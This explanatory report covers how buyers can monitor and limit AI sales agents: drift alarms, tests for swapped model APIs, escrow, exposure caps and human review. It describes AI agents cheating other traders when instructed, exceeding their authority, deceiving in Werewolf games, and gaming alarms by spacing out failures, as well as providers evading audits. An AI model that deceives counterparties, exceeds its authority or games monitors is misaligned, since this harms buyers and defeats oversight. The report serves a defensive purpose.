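| Gradual drift, for example as the agent's memory fills up | Slow, and different for each customer | Ask the supplier to clear the memory, then test again |
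| Takeover by an attacker | Sudden, with new bank details or odd requests | Stop paying and call the supplier on a known number |
| Decision to cheat | Often invisible until a large order fails | Stop dealing and claim damages |
| Change in the market | All suppliers get worse together | Allow more time or pay more |

In a steel shortage, the agent's results get worse even though it works exactly as before. Similarly, an agent whose instructions have always told it to cheat on orders above $10,000 does not change when it receives its first such order, even though the manufacturer experiences a sudden betrayal.

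Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even with full access to the records. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites research on systems of several agents, where the best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the step responsible only 14.2% of the time.

### What an outsider can observe

The manufacturer can see the agent's offers, the wording and timing of its messages, what arrives and when, and any disputes the manufacturer is involved in. It cannot see the agent's model, instructions or memory, or the stock database, and it learns about other customers' orders only if those customers report them.

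The earliest signals are the least informative. A new model may change the agent's style from its first message, but the agent may still quote just as honestly. An attacker or a cheat can also imitate the old style. Reply times may change because a server is busy. Late or faulty deliveries are much better evidence, but they take weeks to appear. If the brackets take five weeks to arrive and the manufacturer orders monthly, it will have placed a second order before it can inspect the first.

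Offers are a useful compromise. If an agent that has always quoted 20 to 30 days starts promising 10 days, the manufacturer can ask why before it orders.

### Why a baseline comes first

A baseline is a record of how the agent behaves when nobody has reason to think it has changed. Without one, a buyer cannot distinguish a change from ordinary variation, and language models vary a good deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A buyer that finds 5% of an agent's answers different from last month's may therefore be seeing only ordinary variation.

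A tester can measure this variation by repeating each question many times in a short period. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) did this with two models, running each prompt 20 or 30 times on each model.

A baseline for failed deliveries takes much longer to build. If one of the first 50 orders fails, the observed failure rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. With ten failures in 500 orders, the interval narrows to roughly 1% to 4%, but few buyers will ever place that many orders with one supplier.

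The manufacturer can avoid this problem by writing an acceptable failure rate, such as 2%, into the contract and testing the agent against that rate. It can then tell if the agent is doing worse than agreed, even if the agent has not changed. This also protects the manufacturer from a supplier that behaves erratically from the start to hide later cheating.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. But if the manufacturer keeps updating its baseline, a slow decline becomes part of it. The manufacturer should also keep the original figures and compare the agent with both baselines.

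### Adding up the evidence deal by deal

Once the manufacturer has a baseline, it can use the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. *Many Steps into One* (2026) credits the version for yes-or-no outcomes to Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999). Suppose the supplier normally fails on 2% of deals and the manufacturer wants to detect a rise to 10%.

1. The total starts at zero.
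2. After each failure, the manufacturer adds ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.61, because a failure is five times as likely at the higher rate.
3. After each success, it adds ln(0.90/0.98), which means subtracting about 0.085, because a success is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. If the total falls below zero, the manufacturer resets it to zero.
5. If the total reaches 4, the alarm sounds.

Two failures can raise the total from zero to at most 3.22, so it takes at least three to trigger the alarm. Three failures within 12 deals are enough. After one failure, 19 successes in a row bring the total back to zero.

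The reset prevents a long run of successes from hiding later failures. Without it, 200 successful deals would take the total to about −17, and the supplier could then fail 13 times in a row without setting off the alarm.

If the failure rate rises to 10%, the total grows by an average of 0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085, or about 0.084 per deal. Dividing 4 by 0.084 gives roughly 48 deals until the alarm. This estimate ignores the reset, which cancels some of the subtractions. A full calculation gives about 43 deals. By then, about four deals will have failed, compared with about one at the old rate.

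### Faster alarms or fewer false ones

With a lower alarm level, the manufacturer detects a change sooner but also accuses more honest suppliers.

| Alarm level | Average deals to detect a rise to 10% | Average deals between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 570 |
| 4 | 43 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 56 | 5,200 |

Raising the level by 1 delays detection by about 12 deals and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same test to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives a general guarantee that an alarm level of ln *γ* keeps false alarms at least *γ* observations apart on average. This limit is very cautious here, since a level of 4 guarantees an average of only 55 deals between false alarms and the true average is 1,770.

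Even an average of 1,770 deals between false alarms may not be enough for a large marketplace. If it monitors 1,000 honest suppliers that each complete one deal a day, it will get a false alarm about every two days.

The figures also depend on the baseline failure rate and the size of the change. If an honest supplier's true failure rate is 4% rather than 2%, false alarms come roughly every 250 deals. If a supplier's rate rises only from 2% to 5%, the total barely tends to grow, so the test needs around 150 deals to detect the change.

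Time is the main obstacle for the manufacturer, because 43 deals take more than three and a half years at one order a month. The supplier can detect problems much faster by applying the test to its own records. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor that learns what an agent's healthy runs look like, then adds up how surprising each later step is. It can raise an alarm before the task fails, but a customer would need access to the supplier's logs to use it.

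### Why the alarm cannot stop a large theft

A supplier that knows the rule can cheat without setting off the alarm. If it cheats on every 20th order, the 19 orders it fills honestly in between always return the total to zero. Its failure rate is then 5%, two and a half times the agreed rate.

A single large theft is worse. If the supplier fills small orders honestly for two years and then steals $40,000, the theft adds 1.61 to the total, the same as a late box of screws. The manufacturer could give larger orders more weight so that one theft would set off the alarm, but the money would already be gone.

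More advanced tests also have this limitation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses an attacker that adapts to a related test. It proves an upper bound on the excess failures that can occur before the alarm. The bound grows with the square root of the number of deals monitored, and it limits the number of failures but not their cost.

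### Testing for a swapped model

A buyer could try to detect a change in the software before it shows up in deliveries. For example, a provider might replace the model behind an existing name in its API, the interface through which an agent's software calls the model.

The supplier may not know which model its agent runs on either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) profiles unofficial resellers of model access, including one that combined more than 54 upstream providers, some with undisclosed origins.

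Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could at best name their family and developer, and that a line of hidden instructions usually made them claim to be a different model. The researchers also compared output distributions. In this test, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often two responses have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If responses from the same source resemble each other more than responses from different sources do, the models probably differ. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the responses between the two groups and repeats the comparison 1,000 times.

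Cai and colleagues used this method to detect when a model had been replaced by a quantized version, a compressed copy that costs less to run. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every response came from the compressed copy. It did better with larger models, but when only 20% of responses came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

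### Two tests that need a copy of the model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that is harder for a provider to recognise, because it sends each question only once and can use ordinary questions.

1. The tester sends 100 questions to the API and keeps one response to each.
2. A local copy of the advertised model answers each question 100 times.
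3. Software scores every response by how highly the local copy ranks each of its words among the possible next words.
4. For each question, the software finds where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores.

If both models are the same, the API's score is equally likely to fall in any position, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. If too many are near one end, the models probably differ. The test reliably detected hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards. It detected heavily compressed models moderately well but almost never detected the lightly compressed versions of two of the three models tested.

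Honest providers complicate all such tests because they run the same model with different settings. They may make its word choice more or less random, discourage repetition or add default instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates these differences. It uses a local copy of the model to measure how surprising each response is, then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, since such a shift probably comes from the provider's settings. If a provider substitutes another model for only some requests, some individual responses remain surprising after this adjustment. The test counts these and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings could plausibly produce.

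On 26 honest endpoints (versions of an API that particular providers run), the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest model to detect was the previous release of the advertised one. When responses were short, API-TAIL detected one deployment of that release 33% of the time, or 62% with 400 requests. It almost never detected another deployment when responses were long.

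With 200 requests and the same tolerance for honest settings, the rank-based test and the comparison of output distributions never detected a 10% substitution. But Mei and colleagues ran these evaluations themselves, using their own adaptations of the rival tests.

Repeated testing also increases the risk of a false accusation. If a buyer ran monthly tests on the endpoint with the 6.9% rate, and the results were independent, the buyer would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The buyer should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

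### Watching one API over time

A tester without a trusted copy of the model can compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. Almost any change to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes.

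Some of the providers were asked to confirm earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so users might have expected those models to stay the same.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of a model's responses. The researchers avoided relying on word probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, reported them. When its randomness is set to the minimum, a model usually begins its response to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words have almost exactly the same probability, and the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model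 tends to separate the two probabilities, so one of the words stops appearing.

The tester first searches for prompts whose responses vary in their first word, and records which words appear. It then repeats a few of these prompts regularly. If two words are equally likely, three responses to one prompt will all begin with the same word 25% of the time, even if nothing has changed. With five prompts, this will happen on all five at once only about 0.1% of the time. The method found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. In a separate run, it monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight.

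| Test | What the tester needs | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing output distributions | Responses from a trusted copy | About $146 a year for hourly tests |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses per test |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | 200 requests, under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor |
| Tracking probabilities | An API that reports probabilities | About $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
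| Tracking tied words | Text responses at minimum randomness | About $2.20 a year for hourly tests |

The yearly figures assume the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

These counts help estimate the rate of unannounced changes, which trust decay depends on. The 2025 figures imply one change per endpoint about every 14 months, and the 2026 figures one about every five months. Providers differed widely. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. These tests tracked only raw models. Operators can also change an agent's instructions, tools and memory, so agents probably change more often than the models behind them.

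### How providers can frustrate the tests

A dishonest provider could serve the advertised model only when a request looks like a test, use another model for a small share of requests, or stop reporting probabilities. Testers can respond by using ordinary questions, changing them often and collecting more responses. Zhu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

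A new technical rule can also block a test, whatever the rule's purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens (words or word fragments) of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which prevented the one-token requests that make tracking cheap.

The manufacturer will find it harder to test the supplier's sales agent, because it usually doesn't know which model the agent is supposed to use, it can't turn down the randomness, and the agent may refuse questions unrelated to brackets. The agent's own instructions also change its responses. When an honest endpoint added instructions, API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of tests with short responses and 99% with long ones. The manufacturer can use these tests on the provider behind its own purchasing agent, but it would have to ask the supplier to test the provider behind the sales agent.

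### A different model may be no worse

Detecting a swapped model does not show that the agent will behave worse. In January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The test based on tied words detected the change, but some customers may have welcomed it. Compression may also do little harm. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a compressed version of a large Llama model scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.

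The same model can also get worse. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Three incidents on the social network X that year involved altered instructions to the chatbot Grok. In BazaarBench, an order to exploit other traders was enough to make GPT-5.4 cheat often.

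A model test is therefore most useful for deciding when to look more closely. If the test signals a change, the manufacturer should ask for a few quotes whose correct answers it already knows, since these test the behaviour it cares about.

### Whether agents drift in use

Recent research uses "drift" in several senses, not only for an agent that gradually gets worse without anyone changing it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that exceed their authority during a task with many steps. Among tasks where this happened at least once in four runs, it happened in about 83–86% of runs on average, which makes it a stable weakness rather than a change over time. When a buyer sees it for the first time, the cause may be a new kind of task rather than a change in the agent.

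*Agent Drift* (2026) describes a gradual decline that becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and later speeds up. These figures come from a simulation, so they reflect its assumptions rather than how often working agents deteriorate. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents in commercial use, but its main accuracy test used 100 prompts written by hand, and its developers had not yet followed real users over time.

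The closest evidence comes from a language model rather than a trading agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The provider can change which version the name refers to, so the reversal may have come from an unannounced update rather than gradual drift. Measuring drift in agents would require following the same agents through real deals for months and recording every change to their software.

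### Pooling results across buyers

One buyer may wait years for enough deals to reveal a change, but buyers who pool their results can detect it quickly. If the supplier has 40 customers that each order once a month, their combined results reach 43 deals in about 32 days. With the alarm level at 4, an honest supplier would face a false alarm about once every 44 months. Pooling also lets buyers compare suppliers, which helps to rule out a market-wide cause such as a steel shortage.

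Pooling can hide cheating against a single buyer. If the supplier fails on every order from one of the 40 buyers and keeps its usual 2% failure rate with the others, the combined rate is only about 4.5%, too low for the pooled total to build up steadily. The cheated buyer's own total would set off the alarm on its third order, so each buyer should keep its own total as well.

The pool also has to verify the reports. Three false complaints in quick succession can set off the alarm against an honest competitor, and 19 fake successes can cancel a real failure. If buyers report bad orders less often than good ones, the pool will detect changes late, and if they start reporting more carefully, an unchanged supplier will seem to get worse.

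Monitoring model APIs is easier to share because customers do not have to reveal their orders. Chauvin and colleagues estimated in 2026 that hourly tests of the cheap endpoints they monitored would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. A single organisation could test hundreds of endpoints and publish the results. It would need to keep its questions secret and change them often, or providers could prepare for them. Reid and colleagues argue that many controls in open environments have to come from shared infrastructure and collective action. A public API monitor would be a cheap way to start.

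### A duty to announce changes

Detecting changes would be simpler if suppliers and providers announced them. Together AI's public changelog made it possible to confirm the Mistral replacement. Chauvin and colleagues argued in 2025 that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects a model's output, including changes to infrastructure.

The manufacturer's contract could require the supplier to give notice before replacing the agent's model or changing its instructions about quotes or what it may remember. The notice should state what will change and when, and which tests the supplier has repeated. Urgent security repairs could go ahead immediately, with notice the next day. Routine updates to prices and stock would not need notice.

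The supplier can only announce changes it knows about, so it needs a similar promise from its model provider, or its own monitoring. The supplier also needs a reason to disclose changes, so the manufacturer should respond to a notice with a few test questions and one smaller order, rather than the terms it gives a new supplier.

Requiring suppliers to announce changes also makes detection more useful. Otherwise, an alarm from a model test may mean only that the supplier made a harmless update. If the contract requires notice, an unannounced change is a breach even if the agent still delivers every bracket on time. Honest suppliers will sometimes forget to give notice, but cheats and attackers will not announce what they are doing. If deliveries get worse soon after an announced update, the manufacturer should suspect the update first. A decline with neither a notice nor a market-wide cause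 gives it more reason to suspect an attack or fraud, and it should call the supplier before paying for the next order.

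## Checks during a deal and limits on what it can cost

The manufacturer wants good brackets at the agreed price, and it can check this directly. If it measures the brackets before it pays, a supplier earns nothing from shipping scrap, so the manufacturer needs much less assurance about the sales agent from tests, records and monitoring. In the BazaarBench simulation, sellers instructed to exploit other traders made almost no extra money if buyers always noticed faulty goods and refused them.

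A bracket is also easier to test than an agent, since it can't behave differently when someone measures it. If a random sample of 150 brackets contains no faulty ones, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that less than about 2% of all the brackets are faulty, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to trial deals. The manufacturer has to choose the sample itself, because the supplier could pick the best brackets.

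Assurance about the outcome does not fully protect the buyer. A gauge will not reveal weak steel, and refusing a delivery can still leave a production line without parts. If the manufacturer were buying a market forecast instead of brackets, it might not learn for a year whether the forecast was accurate. A buyer therefore needs to know more about the seller when the goods are harder to check before payment.

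### One purchase from quote to payment

Suppose the two agents have agreed on 10,000 brackets at $4 each.

1. **Restate the terms.** The agents copy the deal into a fixed form that lists the part number, drawing version, quantity, price, delivery date and inspection method, and both companies sign it. Reid and colleagues recommend such pre-specified formats because ordinary software can validate and log them. Promises made only in the chat do not count.
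2. **Confirm authority.** Each company's permissions system checks its agent's current limit and signs the order, so that neither side relies on an old mandate.
3. **Hold the payment.** The manufacturer puts $40,000 in escrow, where a third party keeps it until delivery is accepted. The supplier can see that the money exists before it buys steel.
4. **Verify delivery.** A person or laboratory named in the form counts the brackets and measures a sample.
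5. **Release or dispute.** If the brackets pass, the supplier gets the money. If they fail, the manufacturer gets it back, or the two companies argue about the result.

The companies should agree on an inspection method in the first step, because agreeing on one after a bad delivery will be much harder. The form should also state what happens if only 9,800 of the 10,000 brackets are good.

Businesses often pay by invoice after delivery, which protects the buyer better than escrow but leaves the supplier at risk of not being paid. Escrow protects both sides, at a cost to the buyer. If the money stays in escrow for two months and the manufacturer could otherwise earn 1% a month on it, the cost is about $800.

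### Who decides whether the brackets are good

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow between agents on Ethereum. It was still a draft in late November 2026. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider has done it. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the money and follows these rules:

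| State of the job | Where the money is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client pays into escrow or cancels |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator accepts or rejects the work |
| Completed | With the provider, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected or expired | Back with the client | Nothing |

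After a deadline set at the start, anyone can trigger a full refund of a funded or submitted job. The client cannot withdraw the money before then, which protects a provider that has started work.

The contract receives only a short reference to the delivered work, such as a digest of a file. It can't measure a bracket, so the payment depends entirely on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard has no procedure for disputes. It also lets the client act as evaluator. A manufacturer acting as evaluator could keep 10,000 good brackets, reject them and recover its $40,000. An evaluator secretly working for the supplier could accept scrap, and the manufacturer would pay for it.

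Both companies therefore still have to trust someone, but they may have better reason to trust an evaluator than each other. A testing laboratory with hundreds of customers has more to lose from a false report than a new supplier. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers propose that evaluators deposit a stake and that software assign them at random, so that a client cannot pick a friend. One evaluator service described there was running on a test network for a fixed fee, without requiring a stake. Random assignment suits digital work that any evaluator can open and check, but brackets need a laboratory that can get to the delivered goods.

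The deadline favours the manufacturer. If the evaluator falls ill or its server fails, the manufacturer can get a refund even though the supplier has delivered. A supplier that needs five weeks to make the brackets should ask for a deadline of perhaps eight weeks. Payment is also all or nothing, so the companies might divide the order into ten jobs of $4,000 to keep one bad batch from holding up payment for the other nine.

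The draft standard requires the client to state the expected price when it pays, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The draft's sample code omits this check, so a provider could raise the price just before the payment goes through, up to the amount the client has allowed the contract to take.

### Why an x402 payment offers less protection

Agents can also pay through x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 and named after the web's error code for "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price and an address. The agent then resends the request with a signed payment. The server checks and settles the payment, or has a separate service called a facilitator do both, and returns the resource.

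This works well for a data lookup that costs a cent but badly for brackets, because the standard payment is final and the goods arrive weeks later. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, point out that none of x402's three payment schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. One scheme uses escrow. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers together. According to x402, buyers have defined rights to refunds and withdrawals. But a signed voucher entitles the seller to payment even if the goods were useless, so this escrow mainly protects money the buyer has not yet spent.

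Developers have built extensions to x402 that hold a payment in escrow and later release or refund it, using a design that Coinbase and Shopify published in 2025. A manufacturer paying a new supplier through x402 should insist on one of these extensions.

Even for instant purchases, the buyer needs to know that the payment matches the service. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) treats this match as a basic security property. Its audit of three software kits and four live services found 11 vulnerabilities. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports that violations of its security rules are widespread in deployed x402 systems.

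Adding escrow creates a timing problem, because the supplier's order system has its own deadlines. If the escrow expires first, the manufacturer can take its money back while the supplier is still holding stock for it. If the stock reservation expires first, the manufacturer's money stays in escrow for brackets that the supplier may have sold to someone else. Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose setting the deadlines together, with a margin for the time a blockchain payment takes to become final. Their proposal, from the company XDC AI, is a design without measured results.

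In their design, the payment service's operator releases the money after the seller's own order system reports the order complete. They acknowledge that this report does not prove delivery. A supplier could mark the brackets as shipped and leave the manufacturer to object within a set period. For a $40,000 order, this period should start when the brackets arrive and give the manufacturer enough time to measure them.

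### Deriving an exposure limit

An exposure limit caps what one counterparty can cost in a deal or a period. To set one, the manufacturer first decides what average loss per deal it can tolerate. If a failed deal loses the full price, the expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the price. The cap is therefore

cap = tolerated loss per deal / failure rate

A record of 300 clean deals puts the failure rate below about 1%. With a tolerated loss of $10, the cap is therefore $10 / 0.01, or $1,000. If the evidence has aged by one half-life, the 300 deals count as 150, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 2% and the cap falls to $500.

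Halving the weight of the evidence may not be cautious enough. If the half-life reflects unannounced changes, there is a 50% chance that the agent has changed. The expected failure rate is then 8.2%, as in the earlier example based on BazaarBench, and the cap falls to $122.

Inspection before payment can raise the cap much more than a longer record can. If the manufacturer detects 95% of bad deliveries and gets its money back each time, it loses the price of only one bad delivery in 20.

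| Evidence and checks | Rate of failures that lose the price | Cap for a tolerated loss of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean deals, recent | 1% | $1,000 |
| The same deals at half weight | 2% | $500 |
| The same deals, even chance of a worse agent | 8.2% | $122 |
| 300 clean deals, recent, plus 95% effective inspection | 0.05% | $20,000 |

Under this rule, the manufacturer would need 12,000 clean deals to justify a $40,000 order without inspection, but only 300 with inspection that detects 97.5% of failures. These figures leave out the cost of inspecting and of waiting for replacement brackets.

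The calculation also assumes that deals fail independently, that large deals fail no more often than small ones, and that a buyer loses no more than the price of a bad deal. The cap should apply to the total of all open orders, since a buyer that orders monthly may place a second order before the first arrives.

### Why a strategic cheat breaks the calculation

A supplier that plans to steal can complete 300 clean deals until its cap reaches $1,000, then take the full amount on the next one. The chance of failure on that deal is 100%. Gatta and colleagues describe the same temptation for any seller whose record attracts larger sums.

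The damage may still be tolerable if the manufacturer counts only its own completed deals. Each honest deal raises the cap by about $3.33, so the supplier must complete 300 of them before it can steal $1,000. The loss then averages about $3.32 over the 301 deals, which is within the $10 tolerance. But 300 deals would take 25 years at one order a month, so buyers want to use one another's records.

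Shared records make the theft much larger. If 40 customers each order once a month, the supplier can complete 300 clean deals in under eight months. If every customer then sets its own cap at $1,000 based on the same record, the supplier can steal $40,000 in one day, or about $118 for each of the 340 deals. AgentValve avoids this by reserving trust as each payment uses it, so two buyers cannot rely on the same trust at once.

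A manufacturer without such a system should set the cap at an amount it could afford to lose, however good the supplier's record. A single cap should cover the supplier's principal and every agent it controls. Otherwise, the supplier could multiply the cap by using 40 agents. When principals are hard to verify, the manufacturer can also cap its total exposure to all new suppliers. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which unfamiliar counterparties an agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what it must verify first and when it must withdraw.

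### Why the purchasing agent should not be the only judge

During a deal, someone has to decide whether the sales agent's explanation for a late shipment is credible, or whether its new bank details are genuine. The purchasing agent is a risky choice for this job, even though it has read the whole conversation, because language models are poor at spotting deception and the sales agent has had many chances to influence it.

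*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, shows how weak this judgement can be. The experiment consisted of 100 games of Werewolf with eight agents each. Two were werewolves, who secretly eliminate the other players and try to avoid discovery in debate. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won ten, and 20 ended without a winner. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other agents guessed. Their guesses were right 52% of the time.

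When the agents called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time. An agent that distrusted every statement would have been right almost as often, because speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive. The agents also suspected the honest doctor more than the werewolves (60.8% against 53.3% on average). A purchasing agent with this weakness might reject honest suppliers as well as believe dishonest ones.

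These figures may be unreliable because the paper is inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements in the abstract but 324 in the results, and a werewolf deception rate of 31% in the abstract but 56 of 74 statements in the results. The speakers' own labels are also an imperfect record of who lied. The number of games won does not depend on these labels, but it measures success at Werewolf, where players have little evidence beyond what others say.

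In the debate experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. Adding agents to the discussion may therefore help little if the sales agent can address them all.

Software that looks for signs of lying is not yet a substitute. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses how language models talk when they play deceptive roles in a Chinese version of Werewolf, and warns against using the results as a lie detector. Its labels record which role each agent had, not whether a particular statement was false. Publishing such signs could also help future agents hide them.

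The manufacturer can check a deal without relying on its purchasing agent's impression of the seller. Ordinary software can compare the price, quantity and bank details with the signed form. A second language model, preferably from another provider, can read the form and the inspection report without seeing the chat, which gives the sales agent far less chance to persuade it. A person should confirm any new bank details by phone. Under ERC-8183, the manufacturer should choose an evaluator other than its purchasing agent, because otherwise the sales agent could get paid by deceiving just one model.

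### Approval, delay and automatic cut-offs

Human approval works only if people have time to think about what they approve. If a purchasing agent places 100 orders a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours. Reviewing only the five largest takes 25 minutes. If only orders above $5,000 need approval, the agent could avoid review by splitting a $40,000 purchase into nine smaller orders, so the threshold should apply to the running total with each supplier.

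The reviewer should see the signed form and how it differs from the last order, because a summary written by the purchasing agent could repeat the sales agent's false claims.

Approval also slows deals. An order that reaches the reviewer at 6 pm on Friday may wait 63 hours until Monday morning, by which time the quote may have expired. A dishonest sales agent can exploit this delay by offering a discount for only ten minutes. The manufacturer should accept losing some genuine bargains, because if it skips review for urgent offers, sellers will learn to use urgency to avoid review.

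A cooling-off period after the agents agree gives people time to notice a mistake. With ERC-8183, it has to come before the manufacturer pays into escrow, because the manufacturer can't cancel alone after that. One extra day lengthens a five-week delivery by about 3%, but the same delay would make a purchase of live price data useless.

Automatic cut-offs act faster than people. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts, how many resources it uses in total and how often it calls its tools. They compare these limits with the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. If a fault makes the purchasing agent place a $1,000 order every minute and a person notices after half an hour, the manufacturer has already committed $30,000. A cut-off after three orders in an hour would have limited this to $3,000.

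Reid and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are hard to set. If the cut-off is too low, it stops all purchasing on a busy but normal day. A rival could also trigger it by inducing the agent to make many small requests. The manufacturer can reduce the harm by setting a separate limit for each supplier and having a person on call to restart the agent.

A cut-off should block new orders but let existing ones finish. If the manufacturer's system also evaluates deliveries, shutting it down completely may cause an honest supplier's job to expire, and the supplier will then lose its payment.

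### Proving a claim and getting a decision

If the brackets fail inspection and the supplier disagrees, both companies need evidence. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of settlement rules published in April 2026. Both sides sign a digest of the final agreement, and every later payment, delivery notice and claim must cite it, so neither company can present a different version of the terms.

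The same idea can protect the record of the conversation. If every message includes a digest of the previous one and carries its sender's signature, neither company can delete or rewrite an earlier message without causing a mismatch in the digests. Each company should keep its own copy, because the other may refuse to produce one.

A signed log shows what the companies agreed and when they sent each message, but not whether the supplier packed faulty brackets or the manufacturer damaged them on arrival. To establish that, the companies need physical evidence, such as sealed samples from the batch and photographs taken at delivery. The log can also be wrong, because a supplier's agent can sign a false delivery notice.

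The contract should name an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both companies agree to accept. If the escrow holder also agrees to follow the arbitrator's decision, the winner doesn't have to chase the loser for the money in escrow.

Arbitration is of little use for small orders. If a manufacturer has a 70% chance of winning and must spend $4,000 it cannot recover, only claims above about $5,700 are worth pursuing. For smaller claims, the manufacturer depends on escrow and its exposure limit.

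### Insuring the deal

Escrow does not help if the supplier needs money before it can start. If it asks for $15,000 in advance to buy special steel, the manufacturer could lose that money even if it never pays for a bad bracket. The Agentic Risk Standard therefore adds an underwriter, a company that accepts the risk for a fee. This resembles a performance bond in construction, where an insurer pays if the builder does not finish the job.

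1. The supplier asks the underwriter to cover the advance.
2. The underwriter estimates the risk and sets a premium for the manufacturer and collateral for the supplier. Collateral is money the supplier deposits and may lose if it fails.
3. If both accept, the manufacturer pays the premium, the supplier deposits the collateral, and the supplier receives the advance. If either refuses, a person at the manufacturer can release the advance without cover or cancel.
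4. An evaluator decides whether the supplier has met the agreement.
5. If a failure is covered, the underwriter repays the manufacturer up to the agreed limit, using the collateral first.

Hua and colleagues tested a simple pricing rule. Let *M* be the advance and *p* the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. Then

collateral = *M* / (1 + e^(−*s*(*p* − *m*)))

premium = *p* × (*M* − collateral) × (1 + *λ*)

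The collateral is half the advance when *p* equals *m*, and *s* controls how sharply the collateral rises around that point. The premium covers the average payout plus a loading *λ* for costs and profit. The table applies the rule to the $15,000 advance with *m* = 20%, *s* = 10 and *λ* = 20%.

| Estimated chance of failure | Supplier's collateral | Manufacturer's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,950 | $157 |
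| 5% | $2,740 | $736 |
| 30% | $10,970 | $1,452 |

The prices are accurate only if the estimates are. If a supplier fails 1% of the time but the underwriter mistakes 5% of good deals for bad ones, the premium is based on a risk of nearly 6%. It rises from $157 to about $860, which makes a careful supplier look careless.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure risk of 15%. Users bought cover if their estimate of the expected loss exceeded the premium, and sellers were less likely to post collateral when the underwriter asked for more. With perfect risk estimates and no loading, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When the loading doubled the premium, they chose cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

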